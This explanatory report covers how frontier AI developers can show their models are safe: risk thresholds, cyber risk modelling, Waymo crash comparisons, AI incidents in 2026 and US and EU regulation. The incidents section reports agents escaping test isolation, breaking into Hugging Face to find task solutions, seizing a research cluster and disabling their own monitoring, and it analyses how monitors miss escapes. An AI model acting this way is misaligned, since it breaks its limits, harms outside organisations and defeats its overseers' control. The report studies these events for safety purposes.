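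Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three questions: whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For an AI system, the model is usually the weakest part, because it has to describe what attackers will attempt and how defenders will respond.

When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about its argument matters mainly because the true figure could be much higher, while it could hardly be any lower. Ord and colleagues agree that, for risks in general, such doubt could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than calculated.

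As with safety cases, a second, independent argument can reduce doubt about a risk estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below one in 10^40, but argues that the chance of an error in the reasoning is far greater. Physicists also argue separately that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions throughout the Earth's history without destroying it.

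Nobody can measure the chance of harm when an argument is flawed, which limits the formula, but it can still be used to work out what a developer would need to establish. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, a claim that the chance of harm is about one in a billion is credible only if the chance of harm would be no more than about one in a million even with the flaw. That requires safeguards that would still work if the main argument were wrong.

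### Risk thresholds for AI

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds to decide when to add safeguards. These thresholds specify the abilities at which a model needs stronger protection. Koessler and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose adding risk thresholds, such as a rule that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of cyberattack by more than a stated number of percentage points.

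They want companies to use these limits mainly to choose better capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a large biological attack. If experts estimate that a model would exceed that limit once novices using it succeed at a set of laboratory tasks 20% of the time, the developer could require stronger safeguards at 10%. The day-to-day decision would then depend on a test result, which is easier to check than a risk estimate.

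Someone would first have to decide what the limit covers. A limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes three years to build. If each kind of attack had its own limit, a developer could meet every limit while the total risk was still too high. American rocket regulators avoided this problem by replacing three limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic gas and blast, with one combined limit roughly equal to their sum.

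The baseline for measuring risk matters just as much. Koessler and colleagues think the limit should usually apply to the risk that a model adds to existing dangers, such as cybercrime. That added risk depends on whether the model is compared with a world without AI or one in which competitors have released similar models. If companies may include the models they expect from rivals in the baseline, each can justify a reckless release by pointing to the reckless releases it expects from others.

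Risk limits from other industries don't transfer easily to AI. Many regulators accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual. If an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be within that limit, but the expected toll would be more than 8,000 deaths a year. Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, but these limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion.

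### SaferAI's cyber models

The nonprofit SaferAI has tried to produce the estimates that such limits would require. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each one, the expected yearly damage is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

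For example, 100 groups that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success would cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by 50%, the total would rise about fivefold, to roughly $100 million. Errors multiply in the same way. If each number could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the total could be off by a factor of 16 in either direction, although independent errors would partly cancel out.

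Murray and colleagues first used crime statistics, case studies and expert review to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. They broke each attack into steps from an established list of hackers' tactics, and asked how likely each step was to succeed if the previous one had. This avoids the mistake of treating the steps as independent.

The researchers then used two sets of test tasks to link AI capabilities to these factors. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software weaknesses. They asked experts questions of the form, "If AI can solve this task, how many attackers will there be?" Neither set measures skill at deceiving people, which matters a great deal for phishing.

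Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached took part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each factor and task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. One scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert, so to cover more scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew thousands of combinations from the estimates to produce a range of total damage.

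In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage, most of all for phishing. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell. The simulated experts attributed the fall to the AI tools of the time getting in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that Claude had left out some of the extreme values in the original estimates, which lowered the average, so the fall may partly be an artefact of the method. The estimates were much higher for a future AI that could solve the hardest tasks.

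The human experts and the experts simulated by Claude differed by 6% on average in their estimates of the probability that a step would succeed. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Claude's estimates were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times Claude's.

The published ranges for the increase in damage cover only the middle half of the simulated results. For the human experts, a few very high results pulled the average above the top of this range, so at least three-quarters of the results were below the average. One expert gave a figure one-third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

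Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities and that defences don't improve. They count only economic damage, so deaths matter only through their economic cost. Their description of the best current AI is already out of date, because it was written a year before GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest cyber range.

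Other researchers have tried simpler methods. Murray and colleagues describe one that multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it, and the probability that harm follows. It uses probability bands instead of exact figures. Wide bands better reflect how rough the estimates are, but two models with very different risks can end up in the same band.

### Should the numbers decide?

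A numerical risk estimate can be tested against data, unlike a vague word such as "significant". If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and crime statistics show no change, the model clearly needs fixing. Experts who disagree about a total can also find out which factor they disagree about. A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk even if it hasn't estimated it. When doing nothing is also a choice, people have to work with rough probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar argument, using the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against the launch.

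If a regulator fixes the risk limit in advance, a company can't change the limit to suit its results, but it can still adjust its risk estimate. A company that wants to release a model can choose favourable assumptions for several uncertain factors, and small changes to each can together bring the estimate under the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that none of them can easily steer the final estimate. Regulators could also make their own estimates, if they had enough experts.

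In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) doubts that good risk estimates will be available in time. Reactor assessments concentrate on a limited set of accidents that damage the core, while AI could cause harm in many poorly understood ways. Well-grounded estimates may be impossible until dangerous systems exist, and risk management in other industries took decades to mature. He prefers rough commitments that companies adopt early and revise often. His objection is now weaker for cyberattacks, because AI systems have since carried out real ones that researchers can study. There is still almost no data for biological weapons.

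Even a careful risk estimate can't settle a decision until someone chooses which measure to compare with the limit, such as the average or the median. Suppose experts think there is an 80% chance that a model would add $100 million a year to the damage from cybercrime and a 20% chance that it would add $6 billion. The average is $1.28 billion, which exceeds a limit of $1 billion, but the median is only $100 million. The NRC uses the average for its reactor goals and also requires its staff to examine the uncertainty behind it. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding a limit could, for example, trigger more tests or give the regulator a chance to block the release.

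## Evidence from systems in use

Murray and colleagues had to base their cyber risk estimates largely on expert judgment because there is little data on what people do with AI systems. Once a system is in use, its developer can start collecting that data. Real users make requests that no tester thought of, connect the system to badly maintained software, and keep using it for months. Some of the resulting failures will be of kinds that nobody had listed, so a proof or a test plan would have missed them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring during training and use as a separate source of evidence, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

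Evidence from use comes late, because people have to be exposed to a risk before anyone can measure it this way. It also misses some failures. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad, and a criminal who gets help from one won't report it. By the time a developer has a year of records about one version, customers may be using a different one.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

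The best record of this kind comes from Waymo, whose taxis drive without anyone at the wheel. Researchers at Waymo have published peer-reviewed comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. The first covered 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%).

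The human crash rate needs to be corrected for underreporting before it is comparable with Waymo's. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but about a third of injury crashes involving human drivers are not reported to police. Suppose police record two injury crashes per million miles. If a third go unreported, the true figure is three. A driverless fleet with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles would then have a rate 80% lower than human drivers, compared with 70% lower without the correction. The 7.1-million-mile study also adjusted for vehicle and road type, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

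*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It used crash descriptions to count only the driverless crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas and years was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Allowing only for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%.

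| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Waymo study | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% lower |
| First Waymo study | 7.1 million | Crashes with a reported injury | 80% lower |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims for damage to property | 88% lower |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims for injuries | 92% lower |
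| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes serious enough to report to the police | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Injury crashes | 81% lower |

The insurance figures are a useful check because they don't depend on police reports. When the researchers compared Waymo only with newer cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varies widely between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts it 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there. Given this variation, it would be risky to assume that the overall 68% reduction will hold in a new city.

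Some of Waymo's advantage may come from where and how its cars drive. Half of their crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers, according to TechSpot. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without passengers, so they had fewer people in them to injure. The human average also includes drunk and tired drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. The results also can't support a claim about freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study period (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

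Deaths remain too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. The American rate was about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, a fleet would have 0.76 deaths on average in 56.7 million miles, and a 47% chance of none. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, which raises the average to 2.7, still too few to measure a reduction with any precision. Serious injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or worse per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21.

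### Why frontier models have no such record

Driverless taxis can be compared with human drivers because crashes are easy to count, millions of people drive the same streets, and the taxis stay within mapped areas. Researchers also know how far the cars have driven, so they can calculate incident rates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares raw counts of driverless-car incidents, which rose very slightly over time, with incidents per million miles, which fell. Neither trend was clear enough to rule out chance, but a regulator who looked only at the counts could have concluded that the cars were not improving.

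Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a rival taxi company, but without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell from that count whether it was safer than Waymo. Frontier AI developers know how many requests their models handle, but to compare the models' safety, an outsider would also need to know how many of those requests concerned a particular subject, such as computer security.

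A language model with a narrow job could build a record like Waymo's. If a bank uses one only to answer questions about card payments, it can count the model's wrong answers and compare them with its staff's. Misuse of a general-purpose model is harder to measure because attackers hide what they do, and a company that suffers a break-in rarely learns which tools they used. The natural comparison is with attackers who have no AI, but they are becoming harder to find. The model's operating domain is also broader, covering anything that users type and any tool they connect.

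Waymo also updates its software, so its millions of miles were driven by several versions. This matters less for a taxi than for a frontier model, because a taxi's task hardly changes, while a frontier model's abilities can grow a great deal between versions.

### What the incidents of July 2026 disproved

Even without rates, experience can disprove a safety claim, since one failure refutes the claim that a barrier holds. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off the filters that block such work in its public products, so safety depended on isolating the test environment. In its first statement, OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing software packages through an internal service. Agents working on separate tasks were also supposed to have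 no contact with each other.

Neither assumption held. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents turned the internal service into a message board and a route to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to their test tasks. Later they gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198, so a trial run on easier tasks might have looked safe.

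OpenAI had several earlier warnings, including one that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates to 27 June.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident; it makes repairs, and testing resumes |
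| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about a break-in |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board their colleagues had seen in May. So a third assumption, that signs of an escape would reach someone able to act on them, also failed. OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were not running during these tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

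The incident also cast doubt on how OpenAI had rated its models. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may have reached a risk level at which OpenAI's own rules required it to pause their development.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests, according to the news agency Anadolu. The earliest case dated from April, about three months before the disclosure. Anthropic had assumed that its tests could not affect anyone outside, but the isolation was misconfigured from the start. OpenAI's isolation failed because agents found ways through it. Testers find that kind of weakness by attacking the barrier, but checking the settings before each test might have been enough to find Anthropic's fault.

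### A replay and a real alarm

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company has since expanded its monitoring. Probes run first, and then other AI models review the agent's reasoning and tool use. If they find something serious, they alert a person.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Diario TI notes that OpenAI carried out the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

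The replay is weak evidence that the monitors work well in general, because the people who built them knew what had happened. OpenAI says that during its investigation it used hindsight to make a monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour in the incident. If the new system includes those changes, a miss would be surprising. Suppose a monitor that works well in general has a 99% chance of passing the replay, and one that works only on familiar incidents has a 95% chance. Someone who thought the two equally likely should raise their confidence that the monitor works well in general from 50% to only 51% after a pass. Catching a new kind of incident would be stronger evidence. If the first kind of monitor had a 90% chance of catching it and the second a 30% chance, one catch would raise that confidence from 50% to 75%.

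In a replay, the recorded agents also can't react to being watched, and no employee has to decide what to do about an alert. That decision matters, because OpenAI had an alert on 27 June and the break-in still happened. Replaying only the incident doesn't measure false alarms, so a monitor that raised an alarm every half hour would pass, even though staff would soon ignore it.

OpenAI had previously used a replay to support resuming use of a paused internal model. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's past misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. That replay had the same weakness because it used only a small set of known cases.

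The September event is better evidence because it was a new event with a live model, and people responded to it. During a training run, a model reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to Business Today, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. The event supports OpenAI's claim about monitoring but counts against any claim about isolation, which had failed again two months after the Hugging Face incident.

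One detected escape doesn't show how many the monitors miss, since the public would have heard the same news if four others had gone unnoticed. OpenAI sensibly looks for some of the misses by sending a random 5% of the activity that its probes do *not* flag to the next layer of review. If that sample turned up three cases of misbehaviour, the probes would probably have missed about sixty in total. The estimate would leave out anything that the reviewer also missed. Agents can also weaken the monitors, as happened twice in October according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

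### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer first gives a system to a small number of users, monitors the results, and widens access only if the safety record stays good. Waymo did this city by city, opening its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. The developer can also broaden its safety claim as evidence accumulates. For example, it might first claim that a model is acceptably safe for a hundred companies, and make a claim about the general public only after those companies have used it for some months.

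How fast access may grow depends on how many failures are tolerable. By the zero-failure bound, a record with no failures is still compatible with three failures in the next stage if that stage has as many uses as there have been so far, and with 30 if it has ten times as many. Either number might be acceptable for wrongly refused refunds.

A staged release also needs a stopping rule fixed in advance, because a developer with paying customers will be tempted to explain away bad news. OpenAI adopted a stopping rule for training and testing in August 2026. Staff are expected to pause an activity if an alert suggests a serious breach and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The monitoring adds an estimated 20%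 to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it collected more evidence from smaller ones.

Someone outside the company may have to enforce the rule. In October 2023, a Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The state could stop the cars quickly because it had licensed them, but it also needed an honest report. For AI models, a regulator would need incident reports and figures on how much people use each model and for what.

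Staged release fails for a harm that can't be allowed to happen even once, such as an engineered pandemic. To keep the worst-case expected number of failures in the next stage below 0.01, the developer could make that stage no larger than 1/300 of all use so far. After a million uses without a failure, the developer could allow only about 3,300 more before stopping to review the record.

Releasing a model in small stages also doesn't limit how severe this kind of harm is, since one user among the first hundred could be enough to cause it. A developer can reduce that danger by choosing trustworthy users, but their clean record is then weak evidence of what a hostile user would do. The first few months could pass without any visible harm while someone is already working on a weapon, and the developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

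Near misses can provide some warning. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and each escape that monitors catch early is a reason to doubt the barrier that failed. But nobody knows how many near misses would precede a catastrophe, or whether any would.

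## What the law asks developers to show

The evidence about a frontier model is usually incomplete when its developer wants to release it. Lawmakers must decide how much evidence is enough and who loses if there is too little. They often do this with a short phrase such as "substantial evidence" or "reasonable care", and changing one word can move the burden of proof from the company to the government.

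### Medicines, medical devices and reactors

Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "substantial evidence" that it works. The law defines this as adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. For decades the FDA usually asked for two such trials. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one trial at the usual statistical threshold, so its chance of passing two is about one in 1,600. Since 1997 the law has also let the FDA accept one trial with other confirming evidence.

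US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. For safety, the company must run all reasonably applicable tests, and the FDA must refuse the drug if the results don't show that it is safe, so inconclusive evidence counts against the company. Since every medicine can do harm, the FDA considers a drug safe when its benefits justify its risks. International guidelines suggest testing a drug intended for long-term use on about 1,500 people before approval. If none of them suffers a particular side effect, the zero-failure bound shows only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 500. Rarer side effects emerge after the drug is on sale.

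The riskiest medical devices, such as heart valves, need "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Under FDA rules, a device meets this standard when "valid scientific evidence" shows that the probable health benefits of using it as intended, with proper warnings, outweigh the probable risks. Valid evidence can include controlled trials, weaker studies and well-documented case histories, but not unsupported opinion. The manufacturer has to provide this evidence before selling the device.

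Nuclear regulators use the phrase "reasonable assurance" differently. Before a reactor can run, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find reasonable assurance that the reactor won't endanger public health and safety, and the applicant has the burden of proof. In a 2009 case about corrosion at the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, opponents wanted the phrase to mean 95% confidence, but the NRC refused to define it as any percentage. The NRC bases its finding on technical judgment and on compliance with its regulations, which fill thousands of pages.

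In all three fields, a public official decides whether to approve a product before it is used, and refuses if the company hasn't made its case. None of the standards requires a guarantee. They work because experts largely agree on what counts as good evidence about a pill, a heart valve or a reactor.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature considered a "reasonable assurance" standard for AI in SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. By that summer, it required developers to write a safety plan that, if followed, would give reasonable assurance that they would not build a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill defined a catastrophe as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a cyberattack.

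Critics thought nobody could give such an assurance about a general-purpose model. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that developers can't predict every use of what they build. The problem was worst for companies that let people download their models, because those companies would have been responsible for changes strangers made. Supporters replied that reasonable assurance is much less than certainty, and that a company that can't give even that shouldn't release the model. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called the bill a bare minimum.

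The critics had a point about borrowing the phrase "reasonable assurance", because the NRC can find such assurance largely by checking a reactor against detailed rules, and no comparable rules existed for AI. But the supporters' reply is also good, because a lack of accepted tests is not a good reason to presume that a product is safe.

In August 2024, Wiener accepted an amendment that changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The new standard depends on how the company behaved rather than on how strong its evidence is. If a developer runs every test that a competent company would run and the results are inconclusive, it cannot offer assurance, but it may well have taken reasonable care.

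American courts sometimes judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a $15 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 3% to 1%. It would save $20 million on average, so leaving it out is careless. A second $15 million safeguard that cut the chance from 1% to 0.5% would save only $5 million on average, so the developer can leave it out and still have taken reasonable care, even though a 1% chance of the disaster remains.

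The argument for the new wording was that courts have applied the duty of care for centuries and companies know roughly what it means. The argument against it was that developers already owed this duty under ordinary negligence law, where the injured person normally has to prove carelessness after the harm. The amended bill still prohibited releasing a model if the danger was unreasonable, but the state could seek penalties only for violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

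Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He didn't say that the standard of care was too strict, so the veto left open whether its wording was appropriate.

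### Publishing a safety plan

A year later, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. But the law sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a company with a weak plan complies as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly.

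The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced the ban with less strict duties, much like California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three laws to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The governor had not yet signed it in June, but by September Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted it among the state laws that Congress might override. An audit can catch a company that ignores its own plan, but following a plan doesn't show that the plan is good enough.

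California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies decide what developers must show to be certified. In its original form, the state would have authorised these bodies to certify developers, and a certified developer would have had a legal defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Certification was voluntary. The defence would have given companies a reason to seek it, but they might have chosen the most lenient certifier. SB 813 is not among the state laws named in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which dates from July. The legislature's two-year session ended in August, so any bill that had not passed by then has to start again.

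### Europe's test of acceptable risk

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

Under the Code, a developer may go ahead only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It has to consider at least four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each one, it defines measurable risk tiers, mostly in terms of what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then explains which tiers are acceptable and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards.

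A developer might decide, for example, that a model needs stronger protection once it scores 50% on a test of laboratory planning. Because the test is imperfect, the developer might act at 40% to leave a margin for error. The developer chooses the test, the limit and the margin, and has to justify all three in a report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time of release. It doesn't have to wait for approval, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines.

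The Code is stronger than the American state laws because a developer that finds a risk unacceptable must stop. But the developer itself decides whether a risk is unacceptable, and the Code sets no numerical limit. The Commission may eventually create a common standard by challenging weak justifications.

### The bills in Congress

No federal law requires developers to show that a frontier model is safe. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government access to models for up to 30 days before wider release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

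The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It has three tiers of duties. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Those that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years must also publish a safety plan and have their compliance audited every year. Those with at least $10 billion in AI spending and over $5 billion in revenue across three years must hire an independent verification organisation, a licensed outside body that judges whether their safety measures are adequate.

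Three other bills take different approaches. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to examine a model before release. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model anyway if the agency missed its deadline. A slow review would therefore help the developer, as it would under the framework for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation described earlier.

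The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to remain able to shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not cover an event like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

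The bill from Sanders and Casar is the strictest, because it bans superintelligence outright. It defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human thinking "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is so wide that some people would argue today's best models already meet it. The bill also covers systems that someone could easily modify to meet it.

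Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators regular access, a company spokesperson said in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

| Law or bill | What the developer must show | To whom, and when | If it falls short | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks are acceptable by its own justified criteria | The AI Office, normally by release | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal | In use; the Commission can enforce the Act |
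| California SB 53 | It has a published safety plan and follows it | The public, by release; the state, for incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same | The public and a state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with outside audits | The public, the state and auditors | State penalties | Enacted |
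| California SB 813, original form | It meets a private certifier's standards | The certifier, if the developer chooses | No legal defence from certification | Not among the enacted laws that Trahan's office names |
| FRONTIER Act | Its safeguards are good enough for benefits to outweigh catastrophic risk | A licensed verifier, at least every six months | It must respond to recommendations; a release can be stopped only if danger is imminent | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |
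| American AI Security Act | Access to the model, and safeguards that the NSA recommends | The NSA, before release | Release generally has to wait | In committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | It can shut the system down | The Department of Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Test results, open to outside evaluators | The public and evaluators | The government can block a release if danger is imminent | A proposal to lawmakers |
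| Sanders-Casar bill | For superintelligence, nothing is enough; other advanced AI must meet rules not yet written | A new federal agency, before development | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" | Introduced, not passed |

None of these laws and bills requires a mathematical proof or a promise of zero risk. Sanders and Casar come closest in their wording, because they demand that rules "ensure" safe development, though they don't define this demand. The FRONTIER Act also uses "ensure", but applies it to a balance of benefits and risks.

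### When benefits "outweigh" the risk

The FRONTIER Act calls a developer's safeguards acceptable if they are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The assessment must consider the probability and size of both. The bill gives no formula, but the natural reading is

sum of (probability × size) for all benefits > sum of (probability × size) for all catastrophes

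A fixed limit, by contrast, caps the risk however large the benefits are. The hypothetical models below show the difference for a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion and a fixed limit of one chance in a thousand per year.

| Model | Expected benefits per year | Chance of catastrophe per year | Expected harm per year | "Outweigh" test | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular general assistant | $200 billion | 1 in 10 | $100 billion | Passes | Fails |
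| The same assistant with strong safeguards | $200 billion | 1 in 2,000 | $500 million | Passes | Passes |
| A specialised research model | $50 million | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | Fails | Passes |

The first row is troubling because the test would allow a 10% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster for a product this useful. Even if the safeguards in the second row cost only $1 million, the developer wouldn't need to add them, since the product's benefits already outweigh the risk. Both reasonable care and Britain's duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable would require those safeguards. The test also allows more risk as a model becomes more useful, and the most capable models are likely to be both the most useful and the most dangerous.

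The comparison is harder when lives are at stake, because the bill doesn't explain how to weigh a death against an economic benefit. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million. By that measure, a 1% yearly chance of killing a million people counts as $130 billion of harm, which is less than the $200 billion benefit, so the assistant still passes. Human extinction, at eight billion deaths, would count as about $104,000 trillion of harm, so a two-in-a-million chance of it would outweigh the benefit. Whether the assistant passes then depends on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of a thousand.

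Different rules also determine which benefits and risks count. Any anticipated benefit seems to count, but a risk counts only if it is "foreseeable and material" and could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If a model helped criminals carry out 10,000 separate frauds of $1 million each, the $10 billion loss would not count.

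The definition lets a developer ignore the risk from information that people can already get elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same ones. This partly prevents developers from using rivals' reckless releases as the baseline for their own model's risk.

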